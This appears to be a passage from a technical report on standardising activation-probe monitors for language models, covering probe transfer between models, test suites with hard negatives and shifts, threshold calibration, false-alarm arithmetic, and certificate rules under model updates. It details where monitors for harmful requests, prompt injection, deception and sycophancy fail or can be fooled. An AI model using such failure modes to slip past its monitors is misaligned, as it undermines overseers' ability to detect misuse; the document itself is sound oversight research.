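In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), Bakker and Louizos moved linear probes directly between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. The moved probes did no better than chance, with a mean AUROC of 0.480 on trivia questions and 0.497 on unsafe replies. Trivia probes averaged 0.966 on the models they came from. Probes transfer more easily between versions of one model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*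 (2026) reports that probes from a base model had similar AUROCs on two of its successors, although the direction for harmful requests had turned by up to 35°.

### Describing an input by its angles to anchors

Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid the problem by describing each input through its similarity to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. The method has four steps:

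1. Every model processes the same anchors, and the developer stores the resulting activations in a fixed order.
2. A model processes a new input.
3. The monitor computes the angle between the input's activation and each anchor's activation in that model.
4. The probe receives the list of angles instead of the activation.

The angle between two vectors u and v is

angle(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

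Suppose model A represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new input as (1, 1). For the first anchor, u·v is 1 and the lengths are √2 and 1, so the cosine is 1/√2 and the angle is 45°. The angle for the second anchor is also 45°.

Model B has three numbers per activation. It represents the same anchors as (0, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 0), and the same input as (0, 1, 1). The cosines between the input and the two anchors are 2/(√2 × 2) and 3/(√2 × 3), which both equal 1/√2. The input therefore becomes (45°, 45°) in both models, so a probe trained on A's angles gives the same score on B.

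Reducing an activation to its angles with a few anchors can lose information. In model B, the inputs (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1) both make an angle of about 54.7° with each anchor, so no probe on these angles could tell them apart. Bakker and Louizos use 300 anchors for trivia and mathematics and 600 for safety, but an activation contains far more numbers than that. The loss was small in practice. On unsafe replies to prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, probes on angles had an AUROC of 0.949 when tested on the models they were trained on, compared with 0.965 for ordinary probes.

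The method must still handle models of different depth. Bakker and Louizos avoid matching individual layers by joining the activations from every layer into one vector before computing the angles. If a two-layer model produces (1, 0) and then (2, 1), the joined vector is (1, 0, 2, 1). For Llama 3.1 8B, the joined vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. The list of angles always has one entry per anchor, whatever the size of the joined vectors. Because the method does not rescale the layers first, layers whose activations have larger norms have more influence on the angles.

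### What survived the move

Bakker and Louizos tested three kinds of monitoring. Their trivia probes predicted either the option a model would choose or the correct one. The safety probes predicted whether Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, would label a model's reply unsafe. The mathematics probes used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer would be right.

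Each model took a turn as the target, with no labels from it available to the probe. The other models each supplied a probe, and the researchers chose the one that did best on the remaining source models. They then calculated how much of the above-chance AUROC survived:

share kept = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (same-model AUROC − 0.5)

The average was 99% for the option a model would choose, 91% for the correct option, 88% for mathematics and 85% for safety. For BeaverTails alone it was 81%, because AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864, or from 0.449 to 0.364 above the chance level of 0.5.

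Losses were larger at a fixed threshold. The table compares probes on angles before and after the move and gives recall at a 10% false-positive rate. For mathematics, recall is the share of correct solutions that the probe identified.

| Test | AUROC, same model | AUROC, moved | Recall, same model | Recall, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 82.0% | 63.5% |
| Toxic-chat (real users' prompts) | 0.875 | 0.836 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
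| Mathematics | 0.818 | 0.780 | 49.1% | 38.7% |

A false-positive rate of 10% is also far too high for a busy service, and these results do not show what the recall would be at lower rates.

Some transfers failed completely. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that was not among the source models, the transferred mathematics probe had an AUROC of 0.524. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.787, so the information was present but the transferred probe could not use it. GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model in that test, but the experiment cannot show whether this caused the failure. Trivia probes worked well on the same model, with a mean AUROC of 0.944 for predicting the correct option. A standard would therefore have to state compatibility with GPT-OSS separately for each concept.

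Probes also transferred unreliably to weaker models. On a general knowledge test, a probe built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.505, about chance, when applied to a 1-billion-parameter one. A probe transferred from the smaller model to the larger had an AUROC of 0.948, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe.

Bakker and Louizos found no measure that reliably predicted, without labels, which transfers would fail. The similarity between two models' arrangements of the anchors correlated at only 0.15 with the AUROC after transfer. Checking whether the old probe works on the new model therefore requires labelled cases from that model, and some of those cases could be used to train a new probe instead.

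The evidence is thinner for deception probes. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used relative representations to move a deception probe between three model families and reported a mean AUROC of 0.933. However, most of the lies came from one role-play template, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so a probe could score well by recognising the template. The mean fell to 0.821 when the method of eliciting lies changed along with the model.

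### Rotating the probe

Another approach is to work out how one model's coordinates correspond to another's and convert the probe's weights to match. In the 90° example, anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in model A appear at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in model B. Rotating the probe's weights the same way changes them from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The converted probe then scores B's activation (−1, 2) at 2, the same score the original probe gives the corresponding activation in A.

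Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, fitted rotations of this kind between six models from four families, using 600 unlabelled sentences and one layer from each model. On three tasks that depend only on the prompt, such as spotting harmful requests, rotated probes kept at least 94% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the target model. Alpman and Altun also ran Bakker and Louizos's method on the same 30 model pairs. When both methods used the same type of probe, the rotation's median AUROC was 0.11 to 0.19 higher, depending on the type.

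More flexible maps did worse, even though they matched the sentences better. One whitened the activations first, rescaling them so that every direction had the same spread and no two directions were correlated. This improved the match between mapped and real activations from 0.60 to 0.68 (as a cosine, where 1 is perfect), but the AUROC of the transferred probes fell from 0.88 to 0.85. Training a map to reproduce ordinary sentences favors the directions in which those sentences vary most, but a concept may depend on other directions. A close match on anchor texts is therefore not good evidence that a transferred probe will work.

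In the main tests, the simplest kind of probe, made from the difference between two averages, transferred to other models as well as or better than logistic regression, which can pick up fine distinctions that exist only in the source model. A developer who chooses a probe for its accuracy on one model may therefore end up with one that transfers poorly.

Rotation also cannot help when the models behave differently. Alpman and Altun tested probes for sycophancy, labelling a case positive if the monitored model changed its answer to match the user's stated view. Logistic-regression probes scored 0.82 on the models they were trained on and 0.62 on others. On prompts that pushed against a model's original answer, the models often disagreed about when to give in (kappa 0.26), so a probe that perfectly predicted when one model gives in would still make many mistakes on another. The test covered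 only 32 claims. A monitor for lying would have the same problem, since two models may lie in response to different prompts.

A separate map for every pair of models also becomes hard to manage. Twenty models would need 380 maps to cover both directions between every pair, and each map could fail in its own way. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes probes that transferred reasonably well between two small Pythia models, but those for code and language identification needed retraining.

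### A shared space with one adapter pair per model

The Universal Activation Bus, the system in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, replaces pairwise maps between models with a common 3,072-dimensional space. Each model has an encoder, which converts its activations into the common space, and a decoder, which converts them back. Twenty models would need 20 encoder-decoder pairs.

The researchers built the space from four source models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B. They took activations from the middle of each model at points where all four had processed the same text. Tokenizers divide text differently, so the researchers used only places where a token ended in every model.

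Before encoding, the Bus standardises each number and whitens the result. For example, if two standardised numbers have a correlation of 0.9, their shared direction has a variance of 1.9 and the direction of their difference has a variance of 0.1. Full whitening would divide the first by √1.9 and the second by √0.1, which shrinks the first and stretches the second about threefold. The Bus adds a small constant to each variance before dividing, so that directions with almost no variation do not become mostly amplified noise.

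Training then rewards three outcomes without changing the language models. Decoding a model's encoded activation should recover the original, one model's encoded activation should decode into another's activation for the same text, and encodings of the same text should lie closer together than encodings of different texts.

After training, the researchers froze the common space and the four existing adapter pairs. To add OLMo 2 7B, they trained only a new encoder and decoder on unlabelled text, using the average of the four source encodings as the target. Existing probes keep working because nothing they depend on has changed. About 10,000 text positions were enough to match the new encodings to their exact counterparts in the other models 99.6% of the time.

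The team trained one probe for each of nine concepts on pooled examples from the four source models. These pooled probes had a mean AUROC of 0.966 on those models, slightly above the 0.963 for probes trained separately on each model. The pooled probes reached 0.959 on OLMo without being changed.

These are good results on fairly easy tests. For several concepts, the positive and negative examples came from different datasets. For toxicity, they were online comments and news articles, which a probe could tell apart by style alone. The probes had a perfect AUROC on OLMo for toxicity, mathematics and sycophancy, but for bias, where the positive and negative examples came from the same dataset, the AUROC was 0.956 to 0.988 on the source models and 0.853 on OLMo. The labels also describe the text, not what the model did, so the results do not address the disagreement that Alpman and Altun found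 on sycophancy.

A space of fixed width may also suit small models better than large ones. OLMo's activations have 4,096 numbers, and decoding recovered only 73% of their variance. It recovered 59% for Qwen3 14B, compared with 98% or more for the source models. The nine probes seemed to work without most of the missing detail, but a monitor for a subtler concept might need it.

### The models that could not join

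Before building the Bus, the researchers screened nine candidate models for compatibility with Llama 3.2 3B. For each candidate, they fitted a linear map from its activations to Llama's on 40,000 text positions. They then used the map to convert the candidate's activations for 4,096 new texts and checked whether the nearest Llama activation came from the same text. A candidate passed if it did for more than half of the texts.

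Four models passed, with success rates of 98.6% to 99.6%. Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5-mini, Yi 1.5 6B and Apertus 8B failed, with rates between 0.1% and 4.7%. Using Qwen as the reference instead of Llama produced the same split. The team later added ten more models without trouble, but all ten came from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families.

The pooled results therefore describe models that had already passed a test of similarity. A standard that required every monitor to use this common space would shut out models from Google, Mistral and Microsoft, however good their monitors were. It could also discourage developers from trying new architectures that might not fit it.

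The screen may reject models on which some monitors would work, because picking out one exact text from 4,096 takes much more precise alignment than separating safe replies from unsafe ones. Bakker and Louizos moved safety probes from Llama 3.1 8B to a Mistral 7B model, with AUROCs of 0.829 and 0.895 on their two datasets. Alpman and Altun's results suggest that the screen could also accept models on which a monitor would fail, since a map can match texts well and still distort the direction a probe needs.

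### Three designs for a standard

A standard could compare monitors in three ways. Each makes a different thing comparable.

| Design | What the models share | What becomes comparable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common coordinates | One probe and a way to express activations | How one fixed decision rule performs on different models | Some models do not fit, and failures are hard to predict |
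| Separate probes, common tests | Test cases, labelling rules and a false-positive rate | Each monitor's detection rate | Raw scores keep their own scales |
| Shared training recipe | Training texts, layer rule and fitting method | What one procedure achieves on each model | The recipe may suit some models better than others |

Common coordinates come closest to making a score of 0.9 mean the same thing on every model, but they do not guarantee it. When Bakker and Louizos moved small neural-network probes between models, the typical size and spread of the angles differed enough to push many scores to the extremes. Mean AUROC on BeaverTails was only 0.577, and rescaling with the target model's own anchors raised it to 0.765. A monitor file for this design would therefore have to specify which model's averages and spreads to use.

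Common coordinates do not settle the threshold either. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from one dataset, then applied it to harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Transferred probes flagged 31% of these, and probes trained on the target model flagged 27%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change in prompts, which affects monitors under all three designs.

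With separate probes, each developer builds whatever works best on its own model, and the standard specifies how to compare the results. Suppose monitor A flags 1% of a common set of harmless texts at a threshold of 2.1, and monitor B does so at 0.6. If A then catches 70% of the deceptive cases and B catches 55%, A is better on that test, even though the raw thresholds can't be compared directly. Developers could also convert each raw score into the share of harmless test texts that score lower. A converted score of 0.99 would mean the same thing on both monitors, at least for texts like those in the test.

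Comparison works best when the concept is a property of the text, because every monitor can then be tested on the same cases. When the concept concerns the model's conduct, the same prompts will produce different cases from different models. If 1,000 prompts lead one model to lie 200 times and another only 20 times, the second monitor's detection rate is based on 20 lies, which may also be of a different kind. The test suite would therefore need a minimum number of positive cases from each model.

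Training monitors by the same method on every model is more useful to researchers than to buyers. Bakker and Louizos trained probes in the same way on three models and tested them on Toxic-chat. The AUROC was 0.896 on OLMo 3 7B, 0.869 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.731 on GPT-OSS-20B. Unsafe replies may be harder to detect inside GPT-OSS, or the method may suit it badly. Each model also wrote its own replies, so some sets may have been harder to classify. A developer who could get 0.85 on GPT-OSS with another method would have good reason to object to a standard that required this one.

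For a first standard, separate probes with common tests are the most practical choice. This approach excludes no architecture and also works for monitors that are not probes. Common coordinates could remain an optional way to build a monitor. Their main benefit is saving labelled data, but the saving can be small. In Alpman and Altun's tests, transferring a probe saved between 4 and 57 labelled examples from the new model, depending on the task. They recommend retraining whenever the original texts are available, and moving a probe when the texts have been lost or must stay private. A moved probe should still be run through the common tests on its new model, because neither its old results nor a close match on the anchors would reveal a failure like the one on GPT-OSS.

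## The test suite and its pass criteria

Common tests let a buyer compare monitors built on different models, provided that every developer runs the same kinds of cases and reports the same numbers. A suite could have five layers:

| Layer | What the tester does | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| File validity | Checks the required fields and hashes, and the number of weights | A missing pooling rule, or weights meant for another model |
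| Known-answer scores | Runs the monitor on published token lists and compares its scores with the reference | A wrong hook point, scaling step or pooling rule |
| Detection | Runs the monitor on labelled cases of the kind it was built for | A monitor that misses the concept |
| Hard negatives | Runs it on harmless cases that closely resemble positive ones | A monitor that responds to topic, vocabulary or formatting |
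| Shifts | Repeats the last two layers with longer texts, other languages, more turns and new subject areas | A monitor that works only on material like its training data |

The first two layers of the test suite have exact answers, apart from rounding, so a monitor should have to pass every test in them. The other three produce error rates. The order matters because a monitor that reads the wrong layer of a model may still detect the concept fairly well, but its detection results would then be for a different monitor from the one in the file.

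### What hard negatives and shifts catch

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) shows why ordinary detection tests need hard negatives. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. Researchers usually test injection probes on runs that contain an attack. They treat the moments just after the agent reads the injected text as positive cases and the other moments in the same runs as negative cases.

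Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. Its AUROC on this test was between 0.91 and 0.98, even though it used neither the model's activations nor the words. The test therefore could not show that a probe had detected an injection.

They then added two kinds of harmless case. A "clean twin" is the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. At the default threshold, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes across six models. Training probes on similar cases reduced these figures to 17% and 11%. Both sets of probes had scored almost perfectly on the ordinary test.

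Shift tests need harmless cases as well as harmful ones, because a change of setting can cause false alarms as well as missed attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors that read text, found that one detector missed far more attacks in code but raised few false alarms there. Another still caught attacks in code but raised more false alarms on legal text. A single score for robustness to new subject areas hid this difference.

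There is much less evidence about language. McKenzie and colleagues included prompts from a multilingual collection in their tests of high-stakes probes, but those prompts also differed from the training data in topic and style. A cleaner test would use the same cases translated into several languages, with native speakers checking that the labels still apply. If detection fell from 80% in English to 50% in Swahili, language would be the most likely cause.

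### Gemini's probes on million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues ran the most detailed published test of shifts in their work on cyber misuse. Their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash have a difficult task because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

The team trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, and tested them on nine kinds of material, including short attacks, conversations that turn malicious only after several turns, harmless security questions and ordinary coding requests. For the long tests, the team placed harmful or harmless requests before, after or within large collections of code. The harmless versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

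The table shows part of the results. Overall error is the team's weighted error rate across all nine kinds of material.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 8.63% |
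| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 2.04% |

Averaging over tokens fails on long prompts because it dilutes the signal. If a harmful request takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens, it contributes about 0.01% of the average. An attention probe can give those tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens can still outweigh them together.

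The selected probe's ten-token windows avoid most of this dilution, even though its training data contained no long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

The moving-average probe would look excellent on long attacks alone, so a length test also needs harmless prompts to expose its false alarms.

No classifier was best on every kind of material. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall error in the table, but it flagged about a fifth of the harmless security conversations. Even the selected probe missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, perhaps because the training data contained only 41 examples of them.

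Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model in a cascade. The cascade accepts prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those it scores above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to the language model. A cascade that used the language model for about 8% of prompts had a lower overall error than either the probe or the language model alone. One version outperformed Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide, however, and the researchers drew the cost curve by trying different thresholds on the test data, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new prompts. A certificate for a cascade would need to name the language model and its prompt, because the probe alone would have different error rates.

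### High-stakes probes outside their training data

McKenzie and colleagues tested a larger change than one in length. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using only examples written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets, most written by people. These covered medical notes, doctors' conversations with patients, posts about mental health, requests to use software tools, and two collections of potentially harmful prompts.

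The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on these datasets, about the same as medium-sized language models that read the text, and needed around a millionth of the computation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither was good enough to be used alone when false alarms affect users, but that a probe could work as a first filter with a much higher false-positive rate.

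Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted language model. A test report should therefore state whether the developer trained on material from the same source as the test. Otherwise, a buyer might take good results on familiar data as evidence that the monitor can handle new data.

Tillman and Mossing found that some probes beat prompted language models even without this kind of adjustment. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference partly to that study's smaller gap between training and test data, and partly to the effort they put into their own prompts. A weak comparison prompt can make a probe look good, so a standard should specify both the prompt and the language model.

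Detection is also likely to be harder in use, because half of the test cases were high-stakes and the sets left out borderline ones. The smallest set had 86 cases, about 43 of them low-stakes. One false alarm among 43 is a rate of 2.3%, so this set cannot measure a false-positive rate of 1%.

### What existing benchmarks measure

Interpretability benchmarks cover many more concepts, usually with fewer cases for each. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared ways of detecting 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote the positive examples, and each method had 144 training examples and about 72 test cases per concept. The benchmark also includes hard negatives that use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about banks that lend money, one might describe a river bank.

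Simple methods did best. The difference between two averages had a mean AUROC of 0.942, linear probes had 0.940, and a classifier that only counted words had 0.914. Individual sparse autoencoder features, chosen by their published descriptions, had 0.695. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions may partly explain this low score.

AxBench is useful for comparing methods across many concepts, but it does not test a finished monitor. Each case is a single instruction with a response, so the benchmark does not show how a monitor handles long conversations. Wu and colleagues also ran a more realistic test in which only about 1% of cases were positive, but they chose the threshold that gave the best F1, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, instead of fixing one in advance. They also rescaled each concept's scores using the lowest and highest scores in the test set,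 which an operator could not do with messages that had yet to arrive.

*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) used a ten-concept version of AxBench with 36 positive cases, 36 random negatives and between two and eight hard negatives per concept. When a concept has only two hard negatives, the false-positive rate on them can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Averaging over the ten concepts can still rank methods, but it cannot certify a monitor for any one concept.

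Another collection, SAE-Probes, has 113 tasks that range from grammar to ethics and abusive language. *GateWatch* (2026) used 24 of them, with up to 3,975 test cases each, although three had only 99. The detection layer could use these tasks, but a standard would have to add hard negatives, shifts and far more harmless cases.

### Why a high AUROC can hide a useless monitor

Suppose 5% of harmless texts score above every harmful text, and the rest score below every harmful text. A random harmful text then outscores a random harmless one 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. But to catch even one harmful text, the operator must set the threshold low enough to flag 5% of harmless texts, so at a false-positive rate of 1% the monitor catches no harmful texts.

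*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports that a prompt injection monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of 38 positive cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. A high-stakes monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 detected 64% of positive cases at the same intended false alarm rate.

An operator who can tolerate few false alarms may also choose the wrong monitor by looking at AUROC alone. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with three language models on short security requests. The probe had the highest AUROC, 0.962 against 0.957 for the best language model, but all three language models did better than the probe when only false-positive rates below 10% were counted.

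For each test set, a standard could require these results at the monitor's fixed threshold:

- the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, and separately on hard negatives
- the true-positive rate for each type of positive case
- the number of cases behind each rate, with a 95% interval
- the same results for a text-only classifier.

The report should give false-positive rates per conversation or task as well as per message. It can also include AUROC as a supplementary metric, since AUROC helps distinguish a monitor that ranks cases badly from one with a badly chosen threshold.

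### One harmful request in 10,000

Harmful requests are usually rare, so even a monitor with a low false-positive rate can send reviewers mostly false flags. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, and its monitor flags 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would receive 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
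|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are harmful. If the same monitor ran on a test set where half the cases were harmful, about 99% of the cases it flagged would be harmful. Neither error rate has changed, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of cases. For half the flags in the million requests to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

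Whether 9,999 false flags are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' system can flag a larger share of traffic because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal. If each flag blocked a user or went to a human reviewer, the same rate could make the monitor unusable. A monitor file should therefore state the intended response to a flag, and the test report should give the expected number of true and false flags per million requests at a few stated rates of harm.

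### How many cases a test needs

A measured rate is an estimate, and a small test gives an imprecise one. If a monitor flags 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts, its measured false-positive rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If it flags 1,000 of 100,000, the interval is about 0.94% to 1.06%. For the earlier service with a million requests, the smaller test's interval corresponds to between about 5,000 and 18,000 false flags.

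The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so making it ten times narrower takes about 100 times as many prompts.

A monitor that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise them in use. In Alfano and colleagues' study, one language model flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but the upper end of the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate was 0.12%. At that rate, a service with a million such sessions a day would have 1,200 false alarms a day.

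The Gemini results show that a test suite can measure false-positive rates much more precisely for some kinds of input than for others. The study used 33,132 short harmless prompts but only 812 long ones. On the long prompts, the selected probe's false-positive rate was 1.2%, with an interval of about 0.7% to 2.2%. The published rates for harmless multi-turn security chats are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the study used only 61 such chats. If so, the probe's 11.5% rate on them comes from seven false alarms and has an interval of about 6% to 22%.

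A standard can allow for this by applying its limit to the upper end of the interval instead of the measured rate. With a limit of 1%, a monitor tested on 1,000 harmless prompts could flag at most three to pass, while one tested on 100,000 could flag 938. A developer with a good monitor would then have a reason to pay for a larger test. For detection rates, the standard needs to apply its minimum to the lower end of the interval. A monitor that catches 90 of 100 harmful cases has an interval of about 83% to 94%, so the result does not establish a detection rate of 90%.

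All these intervals assume that the cases are independent. A thousand prompts made by rewording ten originals contain much less information than a thousand separate prompts. The intervals also account only for chance in drawing the sample, not for differences between the test and real traffic.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

A developer who sees the test results can choose the threshold that suits them best. Suppose that five candidate thresholds all have a true false-positive rate of 1.2%, and the limit is 1%. On a small test, one of them may come in under 1% by luck, and the developer can submit that one. To prevent this, the standard could require four steps:

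1. The developer divides the data so that related cases, such as two versions of one conversation, stay together.
2. The developer sets the threshold on calibration data that played no part in training the monitor.
3. The developer submits the monitor file, including the threshold, and the tester records its hash.
4. The tester runs the test once and reports every result, including runs that crashed.

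Keeping the test cases secret until the third step would make this harder to evade.

Calibration needs enough harmless cases of its own. If a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases and flags only scores above it, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds a limit α is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. For a limit of 5%, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that m must be at least 59 to bring this chance below 5%. By the same formula, a limit of 1% requires 299 cases and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. One of the paper's experiments had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, so its procedure did not set a threshold.

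A properly calibrated threshold can still fail on different material. In the same paper, thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on an agent benchmark. There were enough calibration cases, and by the paper's estimate, the probability of such a large gap arising by chance was about 0.2% for the first monitor. The calibration and test cases must have differed in some way that affected the scores.

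Alfano and colleagues set their probe's thresholds to flag 1% of harmless sessions in the validation data. The probe then flagged 2.0% of harmless security requests and 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions. A "1% threshold" therefore describes the rate on the validation data, and the test report has to give the rate on each new dataset. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that updates to the model can also change the rate.

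An operator can reduce this problem by using its own harmless traffic to set the threshold. A standard could permit this if the developer fixes the procedure in advance, for example "flag the highest-scoring 1% of a sample of 10,000 ordinary messages". The tester would run the procedure on one sample and measure the error rates on another. The certificate would then cover the monitor and its calibration procedure rather than a particular threshold.

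### Comparing the monitor with a text-only classifier

Each monitor should be compared with at least one classifier that reads only the text. The comparison is fair if both use the same training examples, the same part of the conversation and the same method for setting the threshold. A word-counting classifier needs so little compute that every test can require one. A stronger classifier, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, would show whether the task requires understanding the text.

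If a monitor fails to beat word counting, the test has not shown that activations add anything. The cause may be the test's wording, or the concept may be obvious from vocabulary. The monitor could be worth using anyway if it costs less to run or works better on new material, but the developer could not use this result to claim that it detects something hidden in the model.

Beating word counting also doesn't show that a monitor has special access to the model's intentions. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), linear probes had an AUROC 0.060 higher than a word-based classifier on reworded prompts, but did no better than classifiers that used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text's meaning. The probes' advantage over word counting could therefore come from a better reading of the prompt.

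A model computes its activations from its input, so they contain no information about the label beyond what the complete input and the model's weights already provide. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses this argument to show that an ideal classifier with full access to the input could never do worse than one that sees only activations. Real classifiers are far from ideal, and a probe can spare them from repeating the model's work, which is the practical benefit the comparison measures.

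In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate what the original activations contribute to a monitor's performance. Their monitors predicted whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an injected instruction. Some monitors read activations from the original run, while others read activations from the same model as it processed a paraphrased or reformatted copy of the conversation. Monitors with the original activations always did best, but they beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC. Their advantage was larger in cases where paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's behaviour. A standard could include such cases for developers who claim that their monitor needs access to the model's internals.

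How the threshold is set can determine which classifier catches more attacks. Kale and Vishwanath tested a text classifier and a probe on applications that neither had seen in training. When they set each threshold on the new application's ordinary traffic, the text classifier caught 87% of successful attacks and the probe caught 74%. When they kept the thresholds from the old applications, the text classifier caught 38% and the probe 82%. An operator that can reset the threshold for each new application might therefore choose the text classifier, while one that cannot would do better with the probe.

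### A pass mark, levels or a published profile

A single pass mark would not suit both monitors used as first filters and monitors that block users on their own. It is the easiest result to understand, and buyers could put it in a contract or regulators could refer to it in a rule. But if a standard required a monitor to catch 80% of harmful cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, both the best high-stakes probe and the best language model in McKenzie and colleagues' study would fail, even though the researchers suggest using the probe as a first filter. A mark low enough for filters to pass would also admit monitors too inaccurate to block users on their own. Whether a monitor passed would also depend on the difficulty of the test set, so a developer could gain more from easier cases than from a better monitor.

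Graded levels avoid forcing every monitor through the same requirement. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* has three levels, based on how much the evidence supports:

| Level | What the evidence must show | Experiments capped at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The monitor can rank new cases | 2 |
| 2 | It also improves on a strong classifier that sees the same text | 2 |
| 3 | It also works as an alarm, with a threshold fixed in advance, acceptable error rates and enough cases | 0 |

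These levels apply to any concept, and a buyer can use them to see what kind of claim a developer may make. They would work less well for ranking monitors by accuracy. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the selected Gemini probe missed fewer long attacks and raised fewer false alarms on harmless security chats, but it missed twice as many multi-turn attacks. Ranking one above the other requires deciding which errors matter most, which depends on the service.

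A published profile leaves that decision to the buyer. It lists every required error rate, with its interval and the text-only result, and sets no pass mark. A coding service can look first at false alarms on long prompts, while the maker of a companionship app can look first at error rates in long conversations. But no monitor can fail, and a developer could advertise its best error rate and ignore the rest. Many buyers also lack the expertise to interpret the profile.

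For now, a standard could combine a profile with strict requirements for the parts that have clear answers. A monitor would have to pass every file and known-answer test, and its developer would have to fix the threshold in advance, include every shift, meet a minimum number of cases and report the text-only results. Detection rates would go into the profile without a pass mark, because published results vary too much between settings to justify one number. The standards body could add pass marks for particular uses once enough profiles existed to show what good monitors achieve.

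A buyer could then work out what it needs from the profile. Suppose the service with a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, has enough staff to review 200 flags a day. If the monitor catches 90 harmful requests, the staff can also review 110 false flags, which is a false-positive rate of about 0.011%. A profile based on 1,000 harmless prompts could not show that a monitor's rate is this low, even if it flagged none of them. The monitor would have to process about 35,000 harmless prompts without a flag to bring the upper end of the interval down to 0.011%.

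## Model updates and when a certificate lapses

A test profile describes one monitor reading one exact model, so a certificate has to name both. Developers often compress their models to cut costs, fine-tune them on new data or replace them with new versions.

The monitor file contains a hash of the model, so the strictest rule would end the certificate whenever the hash changed, much as Java requires every build to pass the whole test kit. But a hash shows only that something has changed. A workable rule has to distinguish changes that hardly affect a monitor from those that ruin it.

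### Which updates damage a monitor's ranking

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then ran the same probes on updated versions of both. The probes covered four concepts: harmful requests, high stakes, personal information, and the difference between unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them. There were twelve updates:

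- five ways of quantising the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely
- three LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed
- the same three adapters merged into the model's own weights
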